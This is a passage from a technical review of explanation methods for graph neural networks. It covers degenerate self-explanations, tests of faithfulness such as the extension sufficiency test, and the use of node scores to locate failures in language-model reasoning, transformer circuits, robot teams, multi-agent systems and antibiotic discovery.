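For a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, the model predicts negative and gives the green node as its explanation. If one red node turns blue, the model predicts positive and gives the violet node as its explanation, although the green and violet nodes have not changed.

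The green node has no edges, so it can't pass messages between other nodes, and its colour is the same in every graph, so it contains no information about the label. A model given only the green and violet nodes could do no better than guess. The extractor must therefore have compared the red and blue nodes, none of which appear in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

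The code is also arbitrary, because a second model could use violet for negative and green for positive with the same perfect accuracy. A chemist who saw a similar code in a molecular model might conclude that some common atom causes toxicity, and might conclude the opposite after the model was retrained.

### What the theorem proves

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the training losses of several models allow this. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

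- The graph fully determines its correct label.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that each score is either 1 or the model's value for an irrelevant node (0 in SMGNN, $r$ in GSAT).
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- There is an anchor set, a collection of nodes with one for each class, all of which occur in every graph.

Under these assumptions, an extractor that picks the anchor node for the correct class and a classifier that converts that node back into the label can together reach the lowest possible expected loss. The result covers GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin.

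For SMGNN, every prediction is correct and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero. All scores are 0 or 1, so the entropy penalty is zero too. One node has a score of 1, which adds $\lambda_1/|V|$ to the loss, and no explanation with at least one node can add less. For GSAT, the only nonzero term is $\lambda \log(1/r)$ for the single selected node, which is again the minimum.

The size penalty, which is meant to make explanations readable, usually favours a degenerate explanation over a faithful one. In a graph with 60 red and 50 blue nodes, for example, an explanation needs 50 red nodes to guarantee the label whatever happens to the other nodes. Its size penalty is 50 times that of the degenerate explanation, which contains only the green node.

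Real graphs rarely contain a suitable node for every class, but a second theorem relaxes that assumption. The code can instead use small subgraphs, which may differ between graphs, as long as each graph contains at least one that stands for its class. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, using them gives a loss no higher than the correct explanation does.

Both theorems are about which solutions can minimize the loss, and they don't establish which one training will reach. Many solutions can have the same minimum loss, including one that gives a single red node as the explanation for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive ones.

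### Known-unfaithful explanations as a test of the tests

Someone who controls a model's training can also train it to produce degenerate explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such models to test measures of faithfulness, because a good measure should reject explanations known to be unfaithful.

The experiments used the counting task and three other datasets: handwritten digits converted to graphs (MNISTsp), molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations (MUTAG), and sentences labelled by sentiment, each with an added comma and full stop (SST2P). The planted explanations showed background patches in MNISTsp, carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG, and punctuation in SST2P. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any of up to 50 altered graphs changed the prediction, and a necessity test rejected it if any altered graph left the prediction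 the same. The table gives the percentage of explanations each test rejected, as a range over GSAT, SMGNN and DIR.

| Test | Counting | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust fidelity-minus | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fidelity-plus | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

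The counting example shows why the older tests fail:

- Robust fidelity-minus deletes only edges, which never changes the number of red or blue nodes.
- Fidelity-minus keeps only the explanation. If that is the green node, red and blue tie at zero, the extractor picks green again and the prediction stays negative.
- The swap takes the rest of another graph with the same label, so the same colour usually keeps its majority.
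- Fidelity-plus deletes the green node. The classifier really does depend on that node, so the prediction is lost and the explanation looks necessary.

Necessity tests in general fail for the same reason as fidelity-plus. If a model uses a node as a code for the class, it needs that node to make its prediction, however little the node has to do with the class. Requiring an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary doesn't help, because the green node passes both fidelity tests in this example. Requiring stability doesn't help either, because the explanation changes only when the majority changes.

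A plausible explanation can also be misleading. In another experiment, the explanations showed the handwritten digit, as a person would expect, but the models also relied on coloured patches in two corners of the image. Giving the patches another digit's colours cut SMGNN's accuracy from 100% to 0.1%, and GSAT's from 99.9% to 3.4%. Robust fidelity-minus rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's, while the extension sufficiency test rejected 51% of SMGNN's and 54% of GSAT's.

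### The extension sufficiency test

The extension sufficiency test (EST) keeps the explanation and tries different selections from the rest of the graph. Its score is the largest change in output that any of them causes:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

As in the general formula for sufficiency, $G'$ is the altered graph and $d$ measures the change in output. Earlier tests each allow only one kind of alteration, while EST can remove nodes and edges together. EST also takes the maximum of $d$ instead of the average, so an alteration that matters isn't averaged out by many that have little effect.

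Most graphs have too many possible selections to try them all, so a trial keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, and then does the same for each remaining edge.

There are 32 ways to keep or drop the coloured nodes in the graph with three red and two blue nodes. In six of them, blue outnumbers red and the prediction flips, so 50 random trials are almost certain to include at least one flip. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, only about 1.8% of selections flip the prediction, and 50 trials have about a 59% chance of including one. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance of a flip in each trial is below one in a billion.

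This probably explains why EST rejected only about half of the planted explanations in the counting task. For GSAT, its rejection rate rose to about 65% as Azzolin and colleagues increased the number of trials towards 1,000, while the rates of the other tests rose little. A directed search would do better, since deleting only red nodes exposes the planted explanation in even the most lopsided graph.

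A test that rejected every explanation would also have scored well in the table. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained models to give explanations that contained everything relevant, such as all the red nodes of a negative graph. EST rejected 1% of these explanations in the counting task and between 1% and 7% on MNISTsp. The swap test rejected between 35% and 93%, so its high scores on planted explanations are weak evidence that it can separate unfaithful explanations from faithful ones.

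EST may still reject faithful explanations, because its altered graphs can be out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk so that EST rarely passes a misleading explanation. They tested EST on complete explanations only for the counting task and MNISTsp, where they knew which nodes were relevant, so its rate of wrong rejections on MUTAG is unknown.

EST also can't detect redundancy, meaning irrelevant nodes included alongside the relevant ones. Like fidelity-minus, it always passes the whole graph.

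Even an exhaustive version of EST can accept a degenerate explanation. If a graph has red nodes but no blue ones, every selection of nodes gives a negative prediction, so the green node passes as an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that exhaustive EST accepts every "prime implicant" explanation, meaning one that guarantees the prediction whatever else is kept from the graph and has no smaller part that does the same. They leave open whether such an explanation can be degenerate. The graph without blue nodes seems to be an example, although one could argue that a negative label needs no evidence when the graph contains none for a positive label.

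### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same models with their normal losses, adjusting some settings to encourage small explanations. The table leaves out DIR on MNISTsp and MUTAG, where it failed to learn the task.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by fidelity-minus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
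| Counting | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| Counting | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

GSAT and SMGNN differed most on MNISTsp. GSAT's explanations contained the digit and some background, while SMGNN's highlighted background patches. When scored against the marked digit, GSAT's explanations had an AUC of 0.83 and SMGNN's had 0.43, which is worse than chance.

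Azzolin and colleagues made SMGNN's size and entropy penalties 100 times stronger than in their standard set-up, so its result shows what can happen under heavy pressure for small explanations. SMGNN's scores on MNISTsp and MUTAG sometimes all fell below the cut-off of 0.5, so the researchers rescaled them within each graph to run from 0 to 1. A classifier may still be able to use information from many nodes whose scores are small but not zero. The 99.5% therefore shows that the displayed subgraph almost never contained enough to guarantee the prediction, but not that the extractor was using background patches as a code.

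The evidence is clearer on the counting task, where one DIR run gave the violet node as its explanation for negative graphs, much as in the constructed example. One SMGNN run highlighted the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and scored every node zero for positive ones. On SST2P, DIR's explanations for negative sentences consistently highlighted the comma and full stop.

However, a rejected explanation isn't always degenerate. In one GSAT run on the counting task, the explanation was typically a single red node for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive ones. Those colours are relevant, but a single node doesn't show that the model compares two totals. EST rejected 59% of that run's explanations, and fidelity-minus rejected 1%.

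An explanation can have a low rejection rate without being useful. GSAT had a 0% rejection rate on SST2P because it returned the entire sentence as its explanation. SMGNN's 4.3% on the same data is more encouraging because its explanations picked out emotional words such as "worst" and "tragic".

Researchers working on text models had already encountered degenerate explanations. One of their remedies trains a second predictor on the parts of the input that the extractor leaves out, and penalizes the extractor if that predictor succeeds. In the counting task, this should force the extractor to include the red and blue nodes. But DIR uses a similar method and still produced degenerate explanations, and the penalty also encourages the extractor to include more than necessary.

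ProtGNN and PGIB, two other self-explaining models, learn prototypes, which are typical patterns for each class. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the most heavily weighted prototypes and found that predictions changed too little for the prototypes to count as faithful explanations of a class. The original evaluations of both models covered only explanations of individual graphs.

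### Redundant and inconsistent explanations

Weakening the pressure for small explanations brings back redundancy. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examines why models trained on the same data with different random seeds give different explanations, and identifies redundancy as the root cause. When an explanation can include more edges than the model needs, each training run can select different extra edges.

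Redundancy proved hard to eliminate, but combining several models made the explanations more consistent and accurate. The combined explanation describes what the models have in common, which may suit a biologist looking for a pattern in the data. It is less suitable for a bank that has to explain one particular model's decision.

A self-explaining GNN may also select a different subgraph when it is run again on its own explanation. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that these changes mostly affect features that the datasets mark as unimportant. To reduce the inconsistency, they fine-tune the extractor and classifier to make the two explanations match.

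In later work, Tai, Liu and colleagues attribute the changes to message passing. Down-weighting some edges alters the messages that reach the other edges, so the scores of those edges change too. The researchers suggest that edges the model has learned to recognise keep their scores, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings.

In tests on graphs with planted motifs, SMGNN's accuracy was between 95% and 97% when the size penalty was weak, and the motif edges kept stable scores. Accuracy fell to about 93% at a penalty weight of 0.5 and to 81% at a weight of 1, and the motif edges' scores depended increasingly on the edges' surroundings. So a penalty that is too weak produces redundant explanations, while one that is too strong can destabilise the scores of the edges that matter, even when the explanations aren't degenerate.

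Their correction, Self-Denoising, needs no training. It runs the model a second time and lowers the score of any edge whose score changed:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the edge's scores in the two runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 ends at 0.4, while an edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks above the first. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several models and datasets, with about 4–6% more computation.

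A degenerate explanation can still be consistent. Given only the green node, the model in the counting example selects the green node again and makes the same prediction. If the extractor were changed slightly to select the violet node whenever that is the only node present, every explanation in the example would be consistent, and neither fine-tuning for consistency nor Self-Denoising would have anything to correct.

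## Using node scores to locate failures in AI systems

When a language model gives a wrong answer after fifty steps of written reasoning, an engineer wants to know which step went wrong. Some researchers now use node scores to look for it. They turn a record of the system's activity into a graph, train a GNN to predict whether the system will succeed, and run an explainer on the GNN. They then treat the node with the highest score as the suspected fault.

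Treating that node as the fault requires four premises:

1. The graph represents the system correctly.
2. The GNN predicts the system's behaviour well.
3. The score shows what the GNN used.
4. Changing the located node would change the system's behaviour.

Tests of explainers mostly check whether a score reflects what the GNN used. The other premises matter just as much here, because the GNN is often only a stand-in for the system the engineer wants to repair.

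A high-scoring node can be useless for fixing a failure even if the graph, the GNN and the explainer are all good. Suppose a language model writes more steps and makes more mistakes on hard questions. A GNN could then predict mistakes fairly well from many late steps, and a faithful explainer would give those steps high scores. But cutting them wouldn't remove the cause of the mistakes, which is the difficulty of the question.

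Locating failures from node scores requires fewer assumptions when the GNN is itself the system, as when a GNN steers a team of robots. The input graph is then the right one by definition, and the GNN matches the system's behaviour exactly because the two are the same.

### Reasoning steps as nodes

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, apply the full argument to written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Their method, CoT2Graph, works as follows:

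1. A parser splits the text into steps at words such as "Therefore" and "However", and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters.
2. A separate language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads each pair of steps. It decides whether the later step depends on the earlier one, in what way (for example, as an inference or as background) and how strongly, from 0 to 10.
3. The method merges steps that repeat each other into one node.
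4. A GNN with two attention layers and a mean readout predicts whether the final answer is correct.
5. GNNExplainer learns a mask weight for each step, which the researchers divide by the average weight in that trace.

The GNN receives six features for each step and none of the text. Two features give the step's position in the trace, and four are computed from its in-degree and out-degree, the numbers of edges entering and leaving it.

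The main tests used 545 traces that a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, generated for graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 training/test splits of the traces, with the standard deviation between splits.

| Predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of nodes and edges, density and degrees | 60.5 ± 4.5 |
| Length of the trace only | 65.9 ± 3.1 |
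| CoT2Graph without degree features | 66.4 ± 4.3 |
| LCoT2Tree, which represents a trace as a tree | 68.2 ± 2.8 |
| CoT2Graph without position features | 68.3 ± 5.3 |
| Pooled node and edge features, no message passing | 68.4 ± 4.1 |
| CoT2Graph | 70.5 ± 2.3 |

The GNN predicts correctness only slightly better than trace length does, and message passing accounts for only about two points. On traces from a third model, MiMo-7B-RL, the GNN's accuracy was 64.8%, but its macro F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, was only 51.5, compared with 62.0 on the DeepSeek model's traces. Random guessing would score roughly 50, so the GNN probably predicted the more common outcome for most of MiMo's traces.

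Even modest predictions can help choose between several attempts at a question, a task that needs no explanation. When CoT2Graph chose the most promising of five attempts at each question in another benchmark, 54.5% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 43.2% for an average attempt and 50.8% for a model trained to score whole answers.

The graph itself is harder to judge. Banfi and colleagues checked 95 edge labels from only three traces against the majority vote of three annotators, one of them an AI model, and found 85.3% agreement. Even perfect labels would describe the structure of the written argument, which may differ from how the language model reached its answer.

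### What the scores highlight, and what the graph leaves out

In correct traces, GNNExplainer's scores concentrated on the first 20–25% of the steps. Banfi and colleagues read these steps and found mostly planning, such as dividing the problem into parts. In incorrect traces, the scores shifted towards the middle and towards steps with a high in-degree, where the model combines several lines of reasoning. Both patterns come from traces whose outcome the GNN predicted correctly.

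Banfi and colleagues write that "these attributions explain the GNN predictor, not the LLM", and that the pattern does not establish that the highlighted steps cause the error. The pattern therefore does not show that the language model fails when it combines too much at once.

Their results on individual steps are another reason for caution. They trained a second GNN on labels from another AI model, GPT-5 Mini, which had judged each step separately. This GNN identified 65.2% of the relevant steps and 66.5% of the redundant ones, but only 7.9% of the hallucinated steps (those with a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim) and 7.0% of the partly hallucinated ones. Random guessing among the three labels would have found about a third of each, so the GNN must have labelled nearly every step as correct.

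Banfi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that hallucination depends on a step's content, while relevance depends on the step's relations to other steps. That is plausible, but it means the graph holds almost no information about the faults an engineer would most want to find. If a model makes an arithmetic error in step 12 and combines its results in step 30, CoT2Graph may well highlight step 30 rather than step 12.

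Adding the text, as a numerical representation of each step's meaning, lowered the outcome GNN's accuracy to 64.8%, perhaps because 445 traces for training and validation are too few for so many extra features.

### Could the wiring explain the pattern?

Nearly all the edges in these graphs run from earlier steps to later ones, so early steps can influence many others and late steps very few. Consider a trace with one planning step, three middle steps that depend on the plan, and a final step that combines the three. Suppose the GNN has a mean readout and two layers, each of which averages a step with the steps that feed into it. The walk calculation used for GCNs then gives the planning step 72.5% of the influence on the prediction, each middle step about 9%, and the final step about 1%. The planning step would therefore rank first even if the GNN had learned nothing.

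The graph's wiring doesn't explain high scores for combining steps as easily, but the steps' features might. If the mask multiplies a step's features, as node masks usually do, it changes large features most. A step with 15 incoming edges and no outgoing ones has a degree difference of 15, while some of the other features never exceed 1. The mask also moves features toward zero, which isn't a neutral value for them. Position zero marks the start of the trace, so masking step 50 makes it look like an earlier step.

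Banfi and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the scores from the features. A step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of the feature importance in correct traces and 22.8% in incorrect ones. Position and degree are the GNN's only node features, so one would expect the scores to be related to them. The ablations in the table don't establish where the scores come from either, because they only show what the GNN's accuracy depends on.

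Several controls would help:

- Compute each step's random-walk weight in every trace and check whether the scores differ from it. This has to be done trace by trace, because incorrect traces tend to be longer and so have different wiring.
- Run GNNExplainer on untrained GNNs, and on GNNs trained with shuffled correctness labels, to see whether early planning still ranks first.
- Rewire the edges at random while keeping every step's in-degree and out-degree, then retrain. If the accuracy and the scores barely change, the GNN was using degrees and not particular dependencies.
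- Compare combining steps in incorrect traces with steps of the same in-degree and position in correct ones.

Passing all of these tests would show that the GNN had learned something about reasoning steps, but not that changing a highlighted step would correct the answer. One could test this by rewriting the step, letting the language model continue from there and counting how often the final answer changes, then doing the same with a low-scoring step at a similar position. This experiment is feasible because the language models in this study have open weights.

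### Graphs taken from the language model's own behaviour

The graph would be more trustworthy if its edges came from the language model and not from another model's reading of its text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds such a graph with a method called CAGE. The nodes are the words or sentences of the prompt and the output. An ordinary attribution method, such as a gradient or a deletion test, measures how much each earlier node influenced the language model while it wrote each later one. CAGE sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each new node add up to 1.

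If $A$ is the table of these direct influences, the total influence along all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a sum over walks, much like the one for influence in a GCN. For example, suppose the model's final sentence takes 80% of its direct influence from an earlier sentence of its own and 20% from the first sentence of the prompt, and that the earlier sentence depends entirely on the prompt's second sentence. A method that counts only direct influence would give the prompt's second sentence nothing, while CAGE gives it 80%. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods of the direct kind.

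CAGE doesn't need a GNN, so its scores don't depend on how well a GNN imitates the system. Walker and Ewetz still describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. CAGE also drops negative values, so a sentence that almost prevented a wrong answer would score zero, the same as a sentence that had no effect.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces CHARM, a GNN trained on the language model's internal signals. In its graphs, the nodes are words or word fragments, the edges are attention, and the features include the model's internal activations. These features seem better suited to hallucinations than CoT2Graph's six, because activations can reflect what a passage means. But CHARM detects hallucinations rather than explaining them. An explainer could be run on CHARM to look for the cause of a hallucination,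 but one would still have to show that the scores reflect what CHARM used and that changing the highlighted words would change the language model's output.

### Finding circuits by masking the model itself

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the components are attention heads and small feed-forward networks. Each component reads from and adds its output to a shared channel called the residual stream. Information can therefore pass from any component to any later one, and each such pathway is an edge in the model's computation graph.

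*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) adapts PGExplainer to find circuits in this graph. The method runs the transformer on a clean prompt and a corrupted version. A small network scores each edge from the transformer's weights, and the scores determine a random mask. Edges inside the mask keep the message from the clean prompt, while the others carry the message from the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts the small network until the masked transformer gives nearly the same output as the intact one.

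This version has stronger support than CoT2Graph because the mask acts on the transformer itself:

- The computation graph comes directly from the architecture and is exact for the transformers they tested.
- There is no stand-in GNN whose predictions could differ from the transformer's behaviour.
- The researchers can compare the scores with a known circuit.
- Every training step already intervenes in the transformer, by replacing messages and checking what happens to the output.

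Using messages from a corrupted prompt also avoids some of the distortion caused by shrinking messages towards zero, because the transformer actually produces the corrupted-prompt messages.

The known circuits come from the InterpBench benchmark and eight cases that Tan, Maynard and colleagues added. In each case, a compiler turns a short program into a transformer, which determines the circuit. A second transformer learns to perform the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinarily trained model. On 16 held-out cases, PGExplainer had a median AUC of 0.950 for separating circuit edges from the rest. Among the existing methods, only EAP-IG had a higher median.

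That figure is an AUC computed from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Computing the AUC from every possible cut-off instead lowers PGExplainer's median to 0.887 and puts three existing methods ahead of it. ACDC tests the effect of removing edges one at a time, EAP estimates the effects from gradients, and EAP-IG averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. The last two columns of the table give the median results when a method may select no more edges than the true circuit contains.

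| Method | Median AUC, all cut-offs | Share of selected edges in the circuit | Share of the circuit selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |

About half of the edges PGExplainer selected belonged to the circuit, and it missed about half of the circuit's edges. The AUC of 0.950 barely reflects these errors because the median circuit, like a planted motif, contains few of the edges (5.7%).

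Preserving the output doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges, because another route through the transformer may produce the same output. Two other methods in the comparison, both forms of subnetwork probing, learn masks that preserve the transformer's behaviour. The version that masks edges preserved behaviour better than PGExplainer did but had a lower AUC over all cut-offs, 0.855.

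Redundant routes also matter for repairs. When two edges that lead into the same part of the transformer carry corrupted messages, the interaction between their effects on the task score is approximately

$$\Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes in the two messages and $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the task score with respect to that part's input. (Tan, Maynard and colleagues derive this for small changes to one position in the prompt, and only where the score is smooth.) If either edge is enough on its own, as in the OR model, corrupting one of them changes nothing. An engineer who disabled one edge of a correctly identified circuit might then see no improvement and wrongly reject the explanation.

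The method also scores edges rather than nodes, so finding an influential attention head requires converting edge scores to node scores, with the same risk of favouring well-connected parts as in a GNN. A larger limitation is that the evidence comes from small, partly synthetic transformers, with at most 1,520 edges in the held-out cases. There is no established way to obtain a uniquely correct circuit for an ordinary language model. The benchmark's transformers also perform their tasks correctly, so the results show how well PGExplainer finds working circuits, and finding the circuit behind a mistake could be harder.

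Tan, Maynard and colleagues also trained a GNN to recognise circuit edges directly, using 25 cases with known circuits. Its median AUC on held-out cases was 0.946, and 0.926 when they removed all message passing. The small difference suggests that most of the GNN's success came from the features of individual edges rather than from how the edges were connected.

### When the GNN is the system

In some robot teams, a GNN is the control policy. Each robot is a node, its observations are the features, and the edges are communication channels. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tested whether explainers could identify the channels that matter most. They trained teams of three, four and five simulated robots on three tasks: reaching separate goals, passing through a narrow gap and finding a landmark. The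 robots had little or no direct information about each other, so they had to communicate.

Each policy had a single attention layer, and every robot could receive messages from every other. Kailas and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, GraphMask and AttentionExplainer, which reports the attention weights. Across 50 runs of each task, GNNExplainer tended to have the best combined fidelity (fidelity-plus minus fidelity-minus) and GraphMask the worst. They attribute GraphMask's low fidelity to its masks, which can only keep or drop a channel, while the other two methods can give it partial weight.

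They then retrained the policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes each robot to attend to fewer others. AttentionExplainer became the best method on both fidelity and faithfulness, and the policies lost little performance in most tasks.

Part of that improvement may come from how fidelity is measured. Suppose the evaluator multiplies each message by its mask weight. If a robot gives equal attention to itself and four others, AttentionExplainer's mask keeps 20% of each message and the complement keeps 80%. The explanation scores poorly on both fidelity tests, even though equal weights describe this robot accurately. If the robot puts all its attention on one teammate, the mask keeps that whole message, the complement removes it, and the explanation scores well on both tests. The penalty therefore makes policies easier to explain with this kind of mask, whether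 or not the original explanations were wrong.

Kailas and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that lower entropy increases the distance between the explanation and its complement. For a robot with attention weights $\alpha_j$, that distance is $\sum_j |2\alpha_j - 1|$. But the sum stays the same as long as no weight exceeds one half. Five equal weights give a distance of 3, and so does an even split between two of the five, although the split has much lower entropy. The argument therefore applies only when a robot gives more than half its attention to one teammate.

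Here the graph is correct and the GNN needs no stand-in, so the remaining questions are whether the scores are faithful and whether changing a channel would change what the team does. The fidelity tests address part of the second question, because they alter the policy's messages and measure the change in its actions. But they measure one moment at a time, so they don't show whether a small change in steering would prevent a crash two seconds later. In the narrow-gap task, nearly every run included a collision with an object. Blocking the highest-scoring channel for a whole run and counting the collisions would test whether the explainer had found their cause.

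NuGraph2, a GNN used in particle physics, gives a less encouraging example. It classifies the traces that particles leave in a neutrino detector and identifies the type of particle with 95% accuracy. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) used GNNExplainer to find out why the model sometimes mislabels a whole particle track. They chose 16 events where NuGraph2 performed especially badly and learned separate masks for its correct and incorrect labels.

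The scores were almost uniform across the edges. In the example event that Voetberg and colleagues analysed in detail, fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus were both about 0.95, whether the mask targeted correct labels, incorrect labels or a single type of particle. Removing the explanation ruined the predictions, and so did keeping only the explanation. They concluded that the method was unusable for this network.

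They suspect that the graph has too many redundant edges, since an algorithm draws them by joining neighbouring points into triangles, and the resulting edges needn't have any physical meaning. Limiting the number of edges per node supports this, because it gave results as good as the original graph, though random rewiring did not. But if redundancy were the only cause, fidelity-plus should be low, because removing some edges would leave the predictions intact. Near-uniform mask weights could produce the observed values by themselves. If every weight is close to 0.5, both the mask and its complement weaken all the messages, and the network may fail just because its messages are weaker.

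### Messages between language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents also form a graph, in which an edge means that one agent reads another's output. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces E2-Explainer, which scores an edge by blocking one message, keeping everything else the same and running the agents again. The edge's score is the resulting drop in the team's performance on the task. This is occlusion applied to the agents themselves instead of to a GNN that imitates them, so it directly tests whether changing the located edge changes the system's behaviour.

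Task scores are often just right or wrong, so many edges would tie on these scores alone. The method therefore also runs the team five times with and without each edge, groups answers that have the same meaning, and uses the entropy of the groups to measure how much the answers vary. The entropy is 0 when all five answers match and 0.50 when they split four to one. The method raises an edge's score if blocking that edge makes the answers less consistent.

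Blocking a message sometimes improves the result, which gives the edge a negative score and suggests that the message did harm. Li, He and colleagues set these negative scores to zero because they want to know which messages support success, so a harmful message gets the same task score as an irrelevant one. The negative scores are the most useful part of the method's output for finding the cause of a failure, so they are worth keeping for that purpose. Blocking one message at a time also misses redundant errors, such as two agents passing on the same false claim.

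Running the whole team again for every edge takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use the results to train a second model that predicts which edges to keep in a new graph. This model makes its predictions without testing the new system, so an engineer who wants to be sure about a particular failure would have to block the message and run the agents again.

Another option is to train a GNN on failures whose cause is already labelled. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) does this with AFANet, which predicts which agents were at fault and what type of error each one made. Each turn in the agents' conversation is a node. Edges join consecutive turns and turns by the same agent, so they record the order of the conversation, not who relied on whose message. The GNN outputs the location of the fault, so the method uses no explainer and one can measure its accuracy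 directly.

On the benchmark it was trained on, AFANet had an F1 score of 74.2 for naming faulty agents, close to the 76.5 of the best fine-tuned language model and far above the language models without fine-tuning, which reached at most about 42. Its score for naming both the agent and the type of error was only 17.4, although this was still the best result. On a second benchmark, which it was not trained on, its score for naming agents fell to 37.9, below most of the language models tested. A labelled benchmark thus shows much more clearly than GNNExplainer's scores could whether a method identifies the right agents, but the result may not hold for a different team of agents.

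### Checking a located structure in the laboratory

In drug discovery, researchers have used explanations to choose experiments. Wong and colleagues did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Nature). According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026), they measured the antibiotic activity and the toxicity to human cells of 39,312 compounds. They then used groups of GNNs to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

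To explain the predictions, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses, to search for the part of each molecule associated with its predicted activity. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports that these substructures led to a new structural class of antibiotics. It acts selectively against methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and it worked in infected mice.

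Unlike fidelity tests, the experiments provide evidence about the four premises that doesn't depend on how well the GNN handles molecules with missing atoms, because bacteria respond to the actual molecule. If compounds with the located substructure kill bacteria, the explanation has led to something real about the chemistry.

But the experiments don't show that the explanation was faithful. The compounds would have worked even if the GNNs had relied on other features that usually occur with the substructure. The discovery alone also doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* notes that an earlier deep-learning model had found halicin, an antibiotic very unlike known ones, without any explanation of this kind. One could measure the contribution by comparing how many compounds work in two sets with equally high predicted activity,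 one chosen with the help of the substructures and one without.

Later reviews treat the study as a model for the field. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024) presents it as a case study in finding a new class of drug by explaining a GNN, and *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes the move to explainable models as a step towards clinical use. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* also describes MFAGCN, a graph network that combines the molecular graph with three standard chemical fingerprints and identifies functional groups that influence antibacterial activity.

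A chemist who follows a false lead loses some laboratory time but can still discover the error through the experiment. Testing leads by experiment would also suit AI systems, where experiments are usually quicker. A researcher can rewrite a reasoning step or block an agent's message in minutes, then repeat the test hundreds of times with randomly chosen steps or messages for comparison.
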